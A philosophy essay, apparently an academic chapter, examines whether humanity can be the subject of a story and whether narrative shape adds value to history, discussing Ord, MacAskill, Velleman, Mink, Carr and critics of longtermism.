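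Derek Parfit also thought this might be "the most critical part of human history", because if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, only we could found a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. MacAskill, in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, doubts that ours is the most influential time, partly because people's ability to shape events has been growing and will probably keep growing. Someone could agree with him and still compare humanity to a teenager, since people may make their most important decisions later in life, such as at forty.

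Ord is less clear about what he means by the meaning of our time. He says that schoolchildren of the future will study it. But if the twenty-third century is more dangerous, they may study ours only as a prelude. Danto thought that this kind of surprise made it impossible to know the meaning of the present. And if humanity dies out, there will be no schoolchildren, though our time will have been as decisive as a time can be. So the most sensible reading is that our actions matter a great deal, not that danger makes a century better. A firefighter can find meaning in saving a house without being glad that it caught fire, and Ord says that he isn't glorifying his generation.

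A third use of the story concerns value. Ord describes extinction as "the narrative broken off; blank pages". His blank pages, unlike Hegel's, are the lives and achievements that would never happen. In the 2019 talk, he gives five reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. It would harm everyone alive at the time, destroy a vast future, fail the generations that came before us, and show a lack of patience and wisdom. It might also remove the only intelligent life in the universe. Ord might mean that a broken story is bad in itself, as Bennett seems to have felt, but none of his five reasons clearly requires that.

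The second of these inspires Ord most, and it is close to the sum view with very large numbers. He says that almost everything of value lies in the future because almost all of humanity's life does. A reader who thinks that 2, 5, 8 is no better than 8, 5, 2 can fully accept this. Ord also says that extinction would ruin every cathedral and erase every poem, which gives anyone who agrees with Masny about preserving culture a reason to prevent it. Nearly all of the case therefore holds even if humanity's history has no value as a story.

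### Whose future is at risk?

MacAskill was himself a reckless teenager who climbed buildings and once fell through a skylight. He later decided that this was foolish because the chance of dying, though small, was too high. For a sixteen-year-old who would otherwise live to eighty, a 1% chance of dying reduces life expectancy by nearly eight months. By the same reasoning, if humanity would otherwise last another 800,000 years, a one in six chance of extinction reduces its expected future by about 133,000 years.

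The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the teenager is risking his own life. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Wolfendale objects that imagining living every life ourselves makes our duties to other people look like self-interest. He calls the device "only an allegory, not an argument". MacAskill could answer that morality is about putting ourselves in other people's shoes, and that imagining living all their lives is a vivid way to do that.

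For most harms to future people, our behaviour looks worse when we drop the allegory of humanity as a single teenager. A teenager who drives recklessly alone is foolish, but one who does so with passengers wrongs them. People who leave their descendants a ruined climate are like the driver with passengers.

The teenager who dies loses sixty-four years, but when humanity goes extinct, there may be nobody who loses its future. On Bennett's view, people who are never born don't lose anything. Thinking of humanity as a teenager makes it seem that somebody does lose that future, which makes one of the hardest questions about extinction look easy.

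MacAskill separately argues that a world with more happy people is better, other things equal. One of his arguments, which Wolfendale summarises, concerns a woman with a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer from migraines, but if she takes supplements first, she will have a different child who won't. Suppose that creating a person with a good life is neutral, so that having either child is exactly as good as having none. Then the two options must be equally good, but it is clearly better to wait.

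This argument shows that creating a happy person can't always be exactly as good as not creating one, but it doesn't show that creating one is better. Someone may hold that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, and that the two aren't equally good either. Wolfendale says the same about a painting by Matisse and a poem by Mallarmé. A second, slightly finer Matisse may also be neither better nor worse than the poem, even though it is better than the first. So the argument is less decisive than it looks, but it at least addresses the question that the teenager analogy obscures.

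Ord's idea of "civilizational virtues and vices" rests on the same comparison. He thinks humanity, like an adolescent, is impatient and imprudent, and needs to become wise. It is odd to call humanity imprudent for risks that particular people took. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev at first let a local commander decide whether to use nuclear weapons in Cuba. Kennedy had agreed to attack the island if the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and changed his mind when they did. A Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. Most people alive then had no say in these decisions, so it seems unfair to call them reckless.

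The language fits climate change better, because the harm comes from billions of choices with small effects, and each person may be behaving fairly reasonably. Calling humanity imprudent then means that we lack institutions to look after everyone's long-term interests. Ord's practical advice stays the same if we say that directly.

### Dying too young

James Lenman holds that it makes no impartial difference when humanity ends, which would mean that humanity can't die too young. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) allows that it is reasonable to want successors, but for local and personal reasons, not because of a grand narrative of human existence. These reasons also have limits, since it would be wrong to have children merely to keep the species going, knowing that they would suffer badly.

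Lenman could still support much of what Ord wants to do. A disaster with a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today would kill about 80 million people on average, which is reason enough to prevent it. The two disagree about extinction in the distant future. Suppose we could pay a small amount now to prevent humanity from going extinct 50,000 years from now, and people would then flourish for another million years. Ord would regard that million years as an enormous gain, while Lenman would point out that some generation has to be the last in either case.

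Lenman seems right that a species has no natural lifespan to complete, and the table of ages supports him. But Ord doesn't need to claim that extinction would be premature, because he can argue that a million years of good lives would be better than none even if humanity were already very old. Lenman has to reject that argument too. The absence of a grand narrative gives him no reason to, but Bennett's view of people who are never born would.

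### A new version of an old story

Other critics think longtermists have revived the religious story in which a time of trial leads to paradise. Just Tech, a publication of the Social Science Research Council, describes religious and secular visions that share a pattern in which a crisis leads to a perfect new era that rewards the believer. That era may be a heavenly kingdom or a technological society without scarcity.

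Ord's account partly fits. He expects a dangerous period, followed by a state of safety he calls existential security, a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and finally the fulfilment of humanity's potential. He compares history to a journey through the wilderness with fertile lands in the distance, which sounds much like Exodus.

But Ord thinks only that humanity will probably survive, and that the outcome depends on what people do. Even if it does survive, his readers won't live to see the reward. He also says that he isn't telling a morality tale about hubris and its punishment. Löwith complained that the philosophers of progress kept the certainty of salvation after giving up God. That complaint doesn't apply to Ord, who compares our situation to Russian roulette.

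Ord's confidence about what comes after the danger is easier to criticise. He points out that life expectancy has risen from between 20 and 30 years to 72, and literacy from one in ten people to more than eight in ten, and concludes that the pessimist has to explain why progress should stop now. But he also says that farming at first brought more work, worse food and more disease, and that most people stayed close to subsistence until 200 years ago, "the last thousandth of our history". Two hundred years is a short record from which to predict the next million years. The prediction matters because a long future is worth protecting for its own sake only if it is likely to be good. A person who distrusts the story of progress should therefore be less sure how bad extinction would be.

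In the TIME essay *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026) applies the charge to the technology industry, arguing that its leaders' beliefs about the future shape how they develop AI in private. Bucar calls such beliefs an eschatology, the religious studies term for a view of the last things. Bucar says everyone has one, including the socialist Zohran Mamdani, who thinks we can build a better future with free childcare and buses. Bucar also argues that people's beliefs about the future determine what they feel obliged to do today.

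If everyone has an eschatology, having one can't be a fault. We would have to ask which of these beliefs are true and whether powerful people are acting on them without anyone else's consent. It is fair to worry that a handful of companies are doing so, and it would be even if their forecasts were correct. People who share a belief about the future can also disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world, but Yudkowsky wants to stop its development and Andreessen wants to speed it up.

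The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist according to Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, groups longtermism with effective altruism, transhumanism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres distinguishes beliefs about what the future will be like from beliefs about what it should be like. Larry Page, a founder of Google, holds both kinds when he calls digital life the natural and desirable next step in evolution. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) accuses most people in these movements of wanting posthumans to take over from our species, though as transformed versions of ourselves.

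Ord's arguments for preventing extinction don't require that anyone replace us, but he does imagine descendants who enjoy kinds of value unknown to us, "Music we lack the ears to hear". People who think of history as one life may mistake humanity's replacement for its growing up. A teenager who grows up is still the same person, but it is far from obvious that a civilisation of uploaded minds would still be humanity.

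Wolfendale also objects to the idea of maturity in MacAskill's comparison of humanity to a teenager. He reads the teenager as someone who has to choose a career, and the long reflection as a gap year after which humanity settles on its values for good. Kant thought people become mature by thinking for themselves, and Wolfendale takes this to mean that every generation may reject the answers it inherits. MacAskill in effect replies to such worries when he says longtermism supplements ordinary morality and doesn't replace it. Even so, a teenager can usually train for only one career at a time, while billions of people can try many ways of living at once. They may need to agree on how to avoid extinction, but they don't have to agree on what to do afterwards.

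## Whether humanity can be the subject of a story

Ord and MacAskill's teenager has a life that can go well or badly for her, but it is less clear that humanity has one. O'Brien objects that a history has no clear subject, whereas a life has the person who lives it. If so, it is hard to see why narrative relations should make a history better or worse. Masny mentions this objection only in passing, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to extend Velleman's view from lives to histories.

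O'Brien's article, *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), is mainly about Cohen's bias in favour of keeping valuable things. In the case Mirrored Histories, a woman wakes up with no memory. She may be in a history where a valuable thing existed in the past, or in one where it exists now and will last equally long. Suppose she hopes it still exists, and says that a history in which people have lost it is a sadder story. If O'Brien's objection is right, this doesn't explain her hope, because neither history is the story of anyone in particular.

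Velleman's own theory strengthens the objection. If humanity, like the cow in his example, can't care about its life as a whole, then a history that improves is no better for humanity than one that declines, however much individual people care about the difference.

"Subject" can mean several things, as the campaign against smallpox shows. Delegates to the World Health Assembly decided in 1959 that the disease should be wiped out, so they were the campaign's authors. The vaccinators who went from village to village were its protagonists, and the children who would otherwise have caught smallpox were its beneficiaries. A fourth meaning is the bearer of value, the thing we call good or bad. If we say that history is better because people got rid of smallpox, the bearer is history. Nobody filled all four roles, but the campaign still makes sense as a story.

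### What "humanity" refers to

Whether humanity can fill any of these roles depends on what "humanity" means. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts with the dictionary sense, which is all human beings now alive. That group can't have a long history, because nobody who was alive in 1900 is alive today.

She notices that writers often have something longer-lasting in mind. When Ord writes about "our" future and potential, he includes her, although she is forty, expects to live about forty-three more years and doubts that she will make any scientific discoveries. He could mean that humanity is everyone who ever lives. But this group can't rise or decline, because it always has the same members. Ada, Ben and Cleo make up the same humanity whether their lives come in the order 2, 5, 8 or 8, 5, 2.

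A species lasts long enough to be the subject of a story, but it can exist without a common history. Frick's mayfly generations belong to one species, but he says that much of what we mean by "humanity" is missing from their world. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but nobody would make art or discoveries, and many people would say that humanity had ended.

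Humanity could also be a form of life. According to Knutzen, Scheffler thinks that when people care about humanity's survival, they care about something defined by culture and history as well as biology. This is the most promising candidate for the subject of a story, since people can develop, neglect or revive a way of living. But people have lived in thousands of different ways, and it isn't obvious that these are all part of a single form of life.

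Finneron-Burns's own definition combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She would say that humanity had ended if machines replaced us, and also if people survived but all had wretched lives. This may be a sensible way to decide what is worth saving from extinction, but it is awkward for a story, because the protagonist has to exist even in the worst period. If life in the first period of 2, 5, 8 is wretched enough, humanity doesn't exist yet, so the history can't be about humanity escaping misery.

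### Whether humanity can act

Some groups clearly do things that no member does alone. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities are agents. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require three things of an agent:

1. It has beliefs, or other states that represent how the world is.
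2. It has desires or preferences.
3. It can process these states and act on them.

Nearly all physicists believe in atoms and nearly everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war, but this doesn't show that humanity meets the first two conditions, because a belief that most members hold isn't necessarily a belief of the group. List and Pettit studied a voting puzzle that shows why. Suppose three countries vote on whether to stop burning coal.

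| | Warming is dangerous | If it is dangerous, we should stop burning coal | We should stop burning coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country B | Yes | No | No |
| Country C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each country's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A company's board could notice the inconsistency and decide which answer to give up. Humanity as a whole has no meeting where it could do this, so it fails the third condition and probably also lacks beliefs of its own.

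The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member state of the United Nations has ratified. Governments agreed that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, set out to eliminate them, and kept meeting to revise the timetable as scientists learned more. On this problem, they came close to being a single agent. But that agent consisted of governments, not everyone they governed, and nothing like it existed before the twentieth century. Even if we count the United Nations as humanity's agent on every subject since 1945, humanity has been an agent for about 0.03% of the 300,000 years since our species appeared.

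So humanity has not been the author of its history, which matters for whether an AI system that became the author would be taking that role from anyone. This conclusion also fits the earlier doubt about Ord's civilizational virtues, because only something that can make decisions can be prudent or reckless.

The protagonist's role is easier to fill, because many people can share it. A history of abolition is about rebels in Saint-Domingue, campaigners in London and many others who never met. Kauppinen's formula can assign narrative value to what each of them did, since each had goals, but not directly to humanity, which had no goal for these events to promote. "Humanity abolished slavery" is therefore best read as shorthand for saying that many human beings did.

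### Groups that say "we"

David Carr, a philosopher who works on how people experience time and history, requires less of a group than List and Pettit do. *On being historical* (Carr 2021) begins with ordinary uses of "we". "We are building a house" means that the group is building a house by dividing up the work, not that each member is building one. A medical researcher may say that "we" are getting closer to a cure for Parkinson's disease even if she doesn't work on it herself.

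Carr thinks a group of this kind exists as long as its members say and think "we". He insists in an interview, *The Temporality of the Life-Story* (Carr and Gołaszewski, 2026), that this doesn't require a group mind, and that a community can fall apart when its members stop supporting it. In *Narrative and the Real World* (Carr, 2019; first published in 1986), he argues that people tell themselves stories as they act, so historians don't merely add the story afterwards. He also argues that this storytelling is part of what makes someone a person or a group a community.

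Membership gives people a past and a future longer than their own lives. Carr knew his great-grandmother, who was born during the American Civil War and had known her own grandparents, so only one person separates him from people born in the eighteenth century.

Carr suggests that someone who says "We landed on the moon in 1969" may be speaking for the whole human race. Perhaps 600 million people watched the landing, about one in six of those alive. A "we" made up of those viewers leaves out most people then living and everyone who died before anyone had the idea of humanity. A hunter 50,000 years ago may have said "we" about her band, but she couldn't have meant to include us. Carr doubts that his account fits every society. He quotes a specialist's remark that people in ancient Japan had no particular interest in history as such, and he leaves the question open.

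Dipesh Chakrabarty raises more basic doubts in Eurozine's *The climate of history*. "We humans never experience ourselves as a species," he writes. We can work out that the species exists, but nobody experiences being a concept. He is writing about climate change, where people notice a drought or a fire but never what the species as a whole has done to the planet.

He is right about species, but Carr's "we" isn't a biological category. The people who cheered the moon landing weren't experiencing their membership of *Homo sapiens*. Size can't be the whole problem either, because French citizens say "we" about France without having met most of the French. France has shared institutions that people grow up with and other countries to compare itself with, and humanity mostly lacks equivalents.

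Chakrabarty does allow for an "us" that comes from a shared sense of catastrophe. He calls this a "negative universal history" because it doesn't depend on a common identity or goal. Similarly, passengers who have nothing to do with each other acquire a common story when their ship hits a rock. But a shared sense of catastrophe gives humanity a story only from the moment people recognise the danger, and doesn't make the previous 300,000 years part of it.

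Carr also points out that groups cut across each other, so a person's family may conflict with her profession, or her class with her country. Humanity therefore isn't simply the largest in a series of nested circles. A person who says "we" about both her country and humanity may have to choose between them, and in a war she will usually be told to choose her country.

### A person who forgets

Even if people today can speak for humanity, they may not belong to the same subject as people a thousand years ago. The philosopher Daniel Little offers a parable about this in *An allegory for the philosophy of history*. A man whose species has a lifespan of a thousand years forgets whole decades of his life. When he is past eight hundred, he collects documents and other people's recollections for an autobiography. He finds that he attacked and robbed people in his youth, and that in his fourth century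 he seized power and made women legally subordinate to men, until they rebelled. Later he betrayed his friends and denounced one to the authorities. In between, he was a good father and a kind neighbour for centuries at a time.

He is ashamed and asks a sage how to live from now on. The sage advises him to be humble, understand and correct the flaws in his character, try to balance the evil he has done, and work for a better future. Little asks whether humanity could deal with its past in the same way.

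The man's forgetting makes the comparison better, because he learns about his past much as historians learn about ours. A chain of overlapping memories may connect him to the tyrant he once was. At eight hundred he remembers being seven hundred and fifty, when he still remembered being seven hundred, and so on back. A similar chain connects generations, as Carr's great-grandmother shows, but its links are weaker, because a child who hears about a war from her grandmother remembers the story and not the war.

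Intentions also connect the years of a person's life. If the man decides at 790 to write his autobiography, he can carry on with it at 800. A new generation has to choose to take up its predecessors' plans, and may refuse. But this is a difference of degree, since people also abandon their own plans, and the astronomers who continue a star catalogue for two centuries are more persistent than most individuals.

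A bigger problem is that for much of the past there was more than one chain of generations. People in the Americas and people in Europe and Asia had almost no contact for over ten thousand years, so they couldn't remember each other's mistakes or finish each other's projects. If memory and intention make a chain of generations one subject, there were at least two subjects until 1492, and the long separation of Australia and many islands suggests there were several more.

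The parable fails most clearly with the victims. The man harmed other people, but the people whom slave traders harmed were also part of humanity. If humanity were one person, slavery would be something it did to itself, like a man ruining his health by drinking, which is a terrible description of what happened on the slave ships. The sage's advice suits smaller groups better. The Jesuits who ran what is now Georgetown University sold more than 270 enslaved people in 1838, and in 2017 the order and the university apologised to the descendants of those people. The institutions that had done the wrong still existed, and they were apologising to other people.

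### Value that is good for nobody in particular

Humanity is least plausible as a beneficiary. Finneron-Burns remarks that if humanity is something separate from individual people, its good can conflict with theirs. Suppose people had to cut their consumption so drastically to stop climate change that they suffered, but humanity lasted longer as a result. We could say that this was good for humanity and bad for the people. But if we set aside the benefits to everyone who will ever live, it is hard to find any further benefit to humanity itself. Humanity has no feelings, and on Velleman's theory it would at least have to be able to care about its own history in order to benefit.

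Defenders of collective narrative value can accept all of this and say that the value is impersonal. It would then belong to history itself, and no super-person would have to enjoy it. If every value had to make some subject's life go better, O'Brien's objection would also rule out the impersonal values that Masny accepts, such as equality and the variety of species. Anyone who accepts those values needs another reason to reject collective narrative value.

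In Knutzen's example of a relay race, a team wins even though it is not itself a being. This supports the claim that humanity can be a protagonist in the loose sense. It gives little support to the claim that a victory could be valuable if it were good for nobody, because the runners presumably want to win, and winning is good for them.

Treating the value as impersonal also makes it harder to support with Velleman's examples, which are persuasive because it seems better for the person herself if she learns from her tragedy or saves her marriage. If history has no such subject, we can't apply his conclusion to it and have to judge histories directly. Some of those judgments favour narrative value, such as the thought that later campaigners made Susan B. Anthony's work more worthwhile by finishing it. But Anthony was a particular woman with a particular goal, so even this case has a subject,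 and there is less evidence for a value that belongs only to history as a whole.

### People who never joined

About 117 billion people have been born, by a common estimate, and most of them never heard of science or any other project that philosophers attribute to humanity. It seems presumptuous to assign them such a project and then say they are succeeding at it. Knutzen doesn't think a project has to be everybody's, and adds that science has very wide appeal and may be open to everyone, at least as an aspiration. This is a reasonable answer about the future, when more people could take part, but it doesn't address people who died before they had the chance.

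We can answer this complaint better by saying that the value is impersonal than by saying that we are all on one team. If understanding nature is worth achieving, it can be worth achieving whether or not a medieval shepherd shares in the credit, so we don't have to claim that she was part of the effort.

Other people have a stronger complaint, because they were harmed by what others did. Chakrabarty asks why we should blame "mankind" for climate change when the poor have burned so little of the fuel. The word seems to hide the part played by rich countries and by the rich in poorer ones. He replies that this history of capitalism and empire is real, but that all human societies depend on a stable climate. That stability existed long before capitalism, and socialist countries have damaged it too. The complaint and the reply are about different roles, since rich people are the main protagonists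 in the story of how the climate changed, but the change can harm everyone. He exaggerates when he says that the rich have no lifeboats, since they can at least afford to move or buy air conditioning, but his general point holds.

The hardest cases are those where people were forced into a project that succeeded. In the 1840s, the American surgeon J. Marion Sims developed an operation for a serious childbirth injury by practising on enslaved women in Alabama, without anaesthetic. He operated on one of them, Anarcha, about thirty times. Surgeons later used what he learned to help a great many women. In the usual terms of the narrative view, this is a story of repeated failure turned into success, and for a long time people told it with Sims as the hero.

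It would be grotesque to tell Anarcha that she was on the winning team. Someone who thinks the value is impersonal doesn't have to say this, and can hold that the operation was an achievement and that Sims gravely wronged her. But Anarcha could still ask why her suffering should add anything to the value of history, beyond the good the operation did for other women. The best answer is that it doesn't, because the value may lie in the link between an effort that someone freely made and its later success, and she didn't freely make one.

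An average can hide the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the world has two groups of equal size, and over three periods life in one is worth 2, then 9, then 18, while life in the other is worth 2, then 1, then −2. The average is 2, 5, 8, the rising history that so many people prefer, but half of the people belong to a group in decline. Kamm's view, if we apply it to the average, counts this as an improvement. A narrative view can do better because it takes into account how the events are connected, and it matters a great deal whether the first group prospered through its own work or by robbing the second. But the answer then depends on what the two groups did to each other, and we leave that out if we treat humanity as the one protagonist.

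## Whether a better story makes a better history

A historian from each group could write about those three periods. The first would describe a rise from 2 to 18 and the second a fall from 2 to −2, and both could get every fact right. If a better story makes a better history, we need to know which of these stories counts, or how to combine them into one that belongs to everybody.

The American philosopher Louis Mink argues in *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument* (1978) that true stories about the past don't combine in this way.

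### Why histories don't join up

Mink starts from Universal History, the belief that everything people have done belongs to a single story. Kant, Hegel and the poet Friedrich Schiller all held versions of it. In May 1789, Schiller told an audience in Jena that Universal History would let them understand how Europe had reached a stable and lasting peace. The French Revolution began less than two months later. Mink points out that surprises like this couldn't refute the idea, because anyone who believed in the single story could treat them as local details.

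He thinks most people still picture the past as a story that is already there, which historians uncover part by part. This picture depends on a belief that hardly anyone still holds, that a historian could write the one true story of humanity. If the picture is right, accurate histories of neighbouring periods should fit together as maps of neighbouring counties do.

Chronicles, which only list events in order, do fit together like this. Stories have a beginning, a middle and an end, and a longer story puts the same events in different positions. Suppose one historian writes about a success that runs 2, 5, 8, and another writes about a decline that starts from the same peak and runs 8, 5, 2. The combined history goes 2, 5, 8, 5, 2. The 8, which ended the first story and began the second, is now the middle of a third, about a rise and fall. If the success adds 1 to a history's value and the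 decline subtracts 1, it doesn't follow that the combined story adds 0. Mink similarly says that if Sophocles's plays about Oedipus and his family formed one long play, each would be only an act.

This needn't worry someone who agrees with Moore that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. She can say that only the longest story matters, the one that runs from the first human being to the last. Once the last person had died, Danto's difficulty about the unknown future would disappear as well. Mink's difficulty would remain, because a historian who knew every fact would still have to choose which events to include, how to describe them and how to connect them. Mink thinks that evidence can show whether one event led to another, but not which combination of such links is the right story. He concludes that there are no untold stories, only facts that nobody has yet made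 into a story. "Stories are not lived but told", he wrote in an earlier essay, which Nünning quotes.

### Two books about the Dust Bowl

In the 1930s, drought and wind stripped the soil from farms on the southern Plains of the United States. In *A Place for Stories* (1992), the environmental historian William Cronon compares two 1979 books about this disaster. Paul Bonnifield describes resourceful people who lived through a natural catastrophe and made the region prosperous again. Donald Worster describes an economy that ploughed up fragile grassland for profit and ruined it. Cronon observes that the two historians agree about most of the facts.

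We can settle part of their disagreement. Bare fields lose far more soil to the wind than grassland does, so Worster is right that farming helped to cause the disaster. But a reader could accept this and still prefer Bonnifield's ending, since most families stayed and, once the rain returned, were harvesting huge wheat crops by the 1940s. Worster's readers can answer that farmers then ploughed up new land and the dust came back in the drought of the 1950s. It is hard to see what further fact would decide whether the Dust Bowl was a chapter in a story of progress or ruin.

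Some events are the same in both books, though. In 1935, after dust from the Plains had blown as far as Washington, Congress set up the Soil Conservation Service, which taught farmers to plough along the contours of the land. People learned something from the disaster, but less than Worster would have liked. Any argument between him and Bonnifield over how much people learned would be about evidence.

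In *History is never true, but it can be justified*, Kuukkanen holds that historical stories are neither true nor false, but we can still have rational grounds for choosing between them. If so, Worster's may be the better account, but that wouldn't make the 1930s any better. The best book about a famine may be the one that makes clearest how terrible it was, so whether a story is "better" in the sense of better supported has nothing to do with the value of what happened.

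### The longest story

Big History is a recent attempt to tell one story that begins with the Big Bang and includes everyone. In *Mythopoetic imagination as a source of critique and reconstruction*, Patomäki (2019) says it aims to give a globalised world an origin story that agrees with modern science and stays open to correction. It resembles Universal History with more accurate physics, but Patomäki finds two storylines in it that draw on much the same science.

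Patomäki compares two storylines. In the first, we live on an unimportant planet in a universe that came about by accident. Humanity may destroy itself this century. If it doesn't, the Earth may have only 500 million habitable years left, and the universe will eventually run down. Patomäki describes this as a tragedy without heroes, and thinks it encourages people to settle for competition, economic growth and whatever pleasure they can get in a short life. In the second, the universe keeps producing new things, including life and minds, and what people learn can change what happens next. He prefers the second. He argues that scientific theories change so much that nobody should project today's physics over billions of years, and he asks us to imagine the science of the thirty-second century.

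That is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but it gives little support to the hopeful alternative, since the science of the thirty-second century could be grimmer than ours. Patomäki himself warns that people fill gaps in a story with familiar plots and greatly overestimate the chance of events that would make it dramatic. An ending in which intelligence spreads through the galaxy is at least as dramatic as one in which everything dies.

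He also says that stories about the future motivate people by giving their lives meaning. This matters because people who think everything is doomed may stop trying. But the benefit comes from telling the story, so a false story could have it too.

Even if the bleak forecast is right and the longest story ends with a cold, empty universe, it would be odd to call the eradication of smallpox a minor episode in a tragedy. A story long enough to include everyone can still leave out nearly everything that made their lives good or bad. Our species has existed for about 0.002% of the time since the Big Bang, and on that scale the whole history of slavery is too short to see.

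### Drama needs trouble

People also call a story better when it is more gripping, and this sense is the most dangerous one to apply to history. Suppose a terrible war in the second period changed a peaceful history of 5, 5, 5 to 5, 2, 6. The crisis and recovery would make a more exciting book, but the total would fall from 15 to 13. Most readers would prefer that book, but this is no reason to choose the history it describes. Hegel called history's happy periods blank pages, which is a fair remark about what historians find to write about but doesn't show that happy periods are worse.

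William James felt the attraction of trouble at the end of the nineteenth century, after a week at Chautauqua, a summer community in New York State devoted to education and culture. In the passage reprinted by The Sun Magazine, he calls it a middle-class paradise "without a sin, without a victim, without a blot, without a tear". It charmed him, but when he left, he caught himself feeling relieved to escape this "human drama without a villain or a pang" and wishing for something savage to restore the balance.

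James was visiting Chautauqua and judged it partly as a spectator. The people he met there may have had a good summer. Berg's tailor Becca, whose happy life makes a poor story, would probably have liked it there. If we chose histories by how well they would entertain an onlooker, we would be treating the people in them somewhat as the Romans treated gladiators.

James's considered view is better than his first reaction. On the train he saw a workman high up on an iron frame, and realised that he had overlooked the courage in ordinary labour. He concludes in *What Makes a Life Significant* that life's meaning comes from joining an unfamiliar ideal with courage, endurance and "some man's or woman's pains". This requires difficulty, but not villains or victims. A violinist can spend ten years on a hard piece, or physicists fifty years on a hard problem, without anyone suffering a war.

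Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the problem much further by imagining a world in which AI does everything better than people can (reviewed in Hammerton 2024). Tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and brain editing replaces study. Bostrom asks, among other things, whether life there would be interesting. He distinguishes boredom, a feeling that technology could presumably remove, from being boring. A life might still be boring even if the person living it was fascinated by every minute.

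The distinction seems right, since a person could take a drug that made counting blades of grass enthralling. But it matters who would find the life boring. Suppose a million people each fall in love, and it goes much the same way every time. A reader would soon tire of the accounts, but each person falls in love only once, and the others' experiences don't make hers any less absorbing. So repetition across people is a fault in a book but not obviously in a history. Repeating the same year within a single life is harder to defend, because that person's own life then has less variety.

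Hammerton reports that Bostrom would also let AI set people engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. Like chess problems, these would be difficult without requiring a disaster, and they might satisfy the violinist. They would still disappoint a reader who wanted a villain and some sorrow, but that disappointment is acceptable.

### What makes something a story

A defender of collective narrative value can reply that Velleman's examples were about links between events, such as learning from a tragedy, not about whether a life is exciting or entertaining. This reply seems correct, and Velleman's later work makes it easier to see why.

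In *Narrative Explanation* (2003), Velleman asks what turns a series of events into a story. The novelist E. M. Forster wrote that "The king died and then the queen died" becomes a plot when "of grief" is added. Noël Carroll, a philosopher of art, similarly thinks that earlier events in a narrative must help to cause later ones. Velleman disagrees, citing Aristotle's example of a man who murders Mitys and is later killed when a statue of Mitys falls on him. Even if the statue fell by accident, this is a good story because it arouses the audience's indignation and then satisfies it.

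Velleman argues that a description of events is a story if it reliably leads an audience through a sequence of emotions to a resting point. Fear and hope are good beginnings because they are unstable and lead to other emotions. A story can end well in grief or gratification because these respond to a loss or gain that is already final. Events themselves never begin or end in this sense, since every event has earlier causes and later effects.

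The theory was meant to explain how stories help us understand things, but it also bears on their value. A tragedy ends in grief and a comedy in gratification, and both are complete stories. So 8, 5, 2 is as much a story as 2, 5, 8, and may be a better one. The flat history 5, 5, 5 is hardly a story at all, though the people in it may be doing well.

Velleman's two works also treat luck differently. In *Well-Being and Time*, the politician who wins the lottery after years of struggle has a worse life than the one who succeeds through his own efforts, because the lottery winner's struggles led to nothing. In *Narrative Explanation*, a winning lottery ticket can complete a story as long as it resolves the feelings that earlier events aroused. The lottery winner's life could therefore make a satisfying story and still lack what Velleman valued in the other politician's life.

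Velleman thinks that when a story settles our feelings about some events, we easily imagine that we understand what caused them. Prescott-Couch (2024) describes the natural thought behind this worry, that choosing events to make a good story is different from choosing them to make a good explanation. Velleman warns philosophers of law that a jury may believe a story for no good reason. We might make a similar mistake about value. When someone learns from her tragedy, the lesson settles our feelings about it, but when she reads the encyclopedia instead, our feelings stay unsettled. Perhaps we prefer the first life only because it leaves us more comfortable. Velleman doesn't say this about his best-known example, but it is a fair suspicion.

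We can test this with cases that separate the satisfaction of a good ending from the link between earlier and later events. If twins separated at birth by an accident meet again by a fluke, the ending is very satisfying and it is good that they are together, but the fluke doesn't redeem the years they lost. If the astronomer's star catalogue leads, two centuries later, only to a small correction to a theory, hardly anyone would feel moved. Yet it still seems better that the correction came from her catalogue than from somewhere else while her catalogue rotted in a cellar. The difference is small, and a determined defender of the sum view will deny it. But it can't come from the pleasure of a good ending, because this ending gives little pleasure.

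### Links that don't depend on the telling

Mink's argument is compatible with values of this kind. He allows that evidence can settle disputes about particular links, and denies only that it can show which combination of them is right. On this view, evidence can settle whether the astronomer's catalogue led to the correction, but not whether her century was the dawn of modern science, because that depends on what else the historian includes.

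Mink has one more argument, which is a problem even for single links. He thinks the past does not come already divided into events. A war consists of battles, and a battle consists of what thousands of soldiers did. The French Revolution can be one event in one story and countless events in another. The same could be true of achievements. We can describe the British campaign against the slave trade as one effort that succeeded, or as a series of attempts in Parliament, most of which failed. Suppose there were six defeats and one victory, and each success adds 1 to the value of a history while each failure subtracts 1. The campaign then adds 1 on the first description and subtracts 5 on the second, so the value seems to depend on how we tell the story after all.

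The best answer is that the campaigners had already divided it up themselves. They formed a committee in 1787 to end the slave trade, not to win a particular vote, and that goal determined what would count as finishing. Mink himself says that historians should understand how people described their own actions before offering new descriptions. Carr's view that people tell themselves stories as they act is more plausible here than for humanity as a whole. A historian can choose whether to begin the story of abolition in 1688 or 1787, but she can't choose what the committee was trying to do. Kauppinen's approach also helps, since it weighs an effort by how much people put into it and how valuable its goal was, instead of counting successes.

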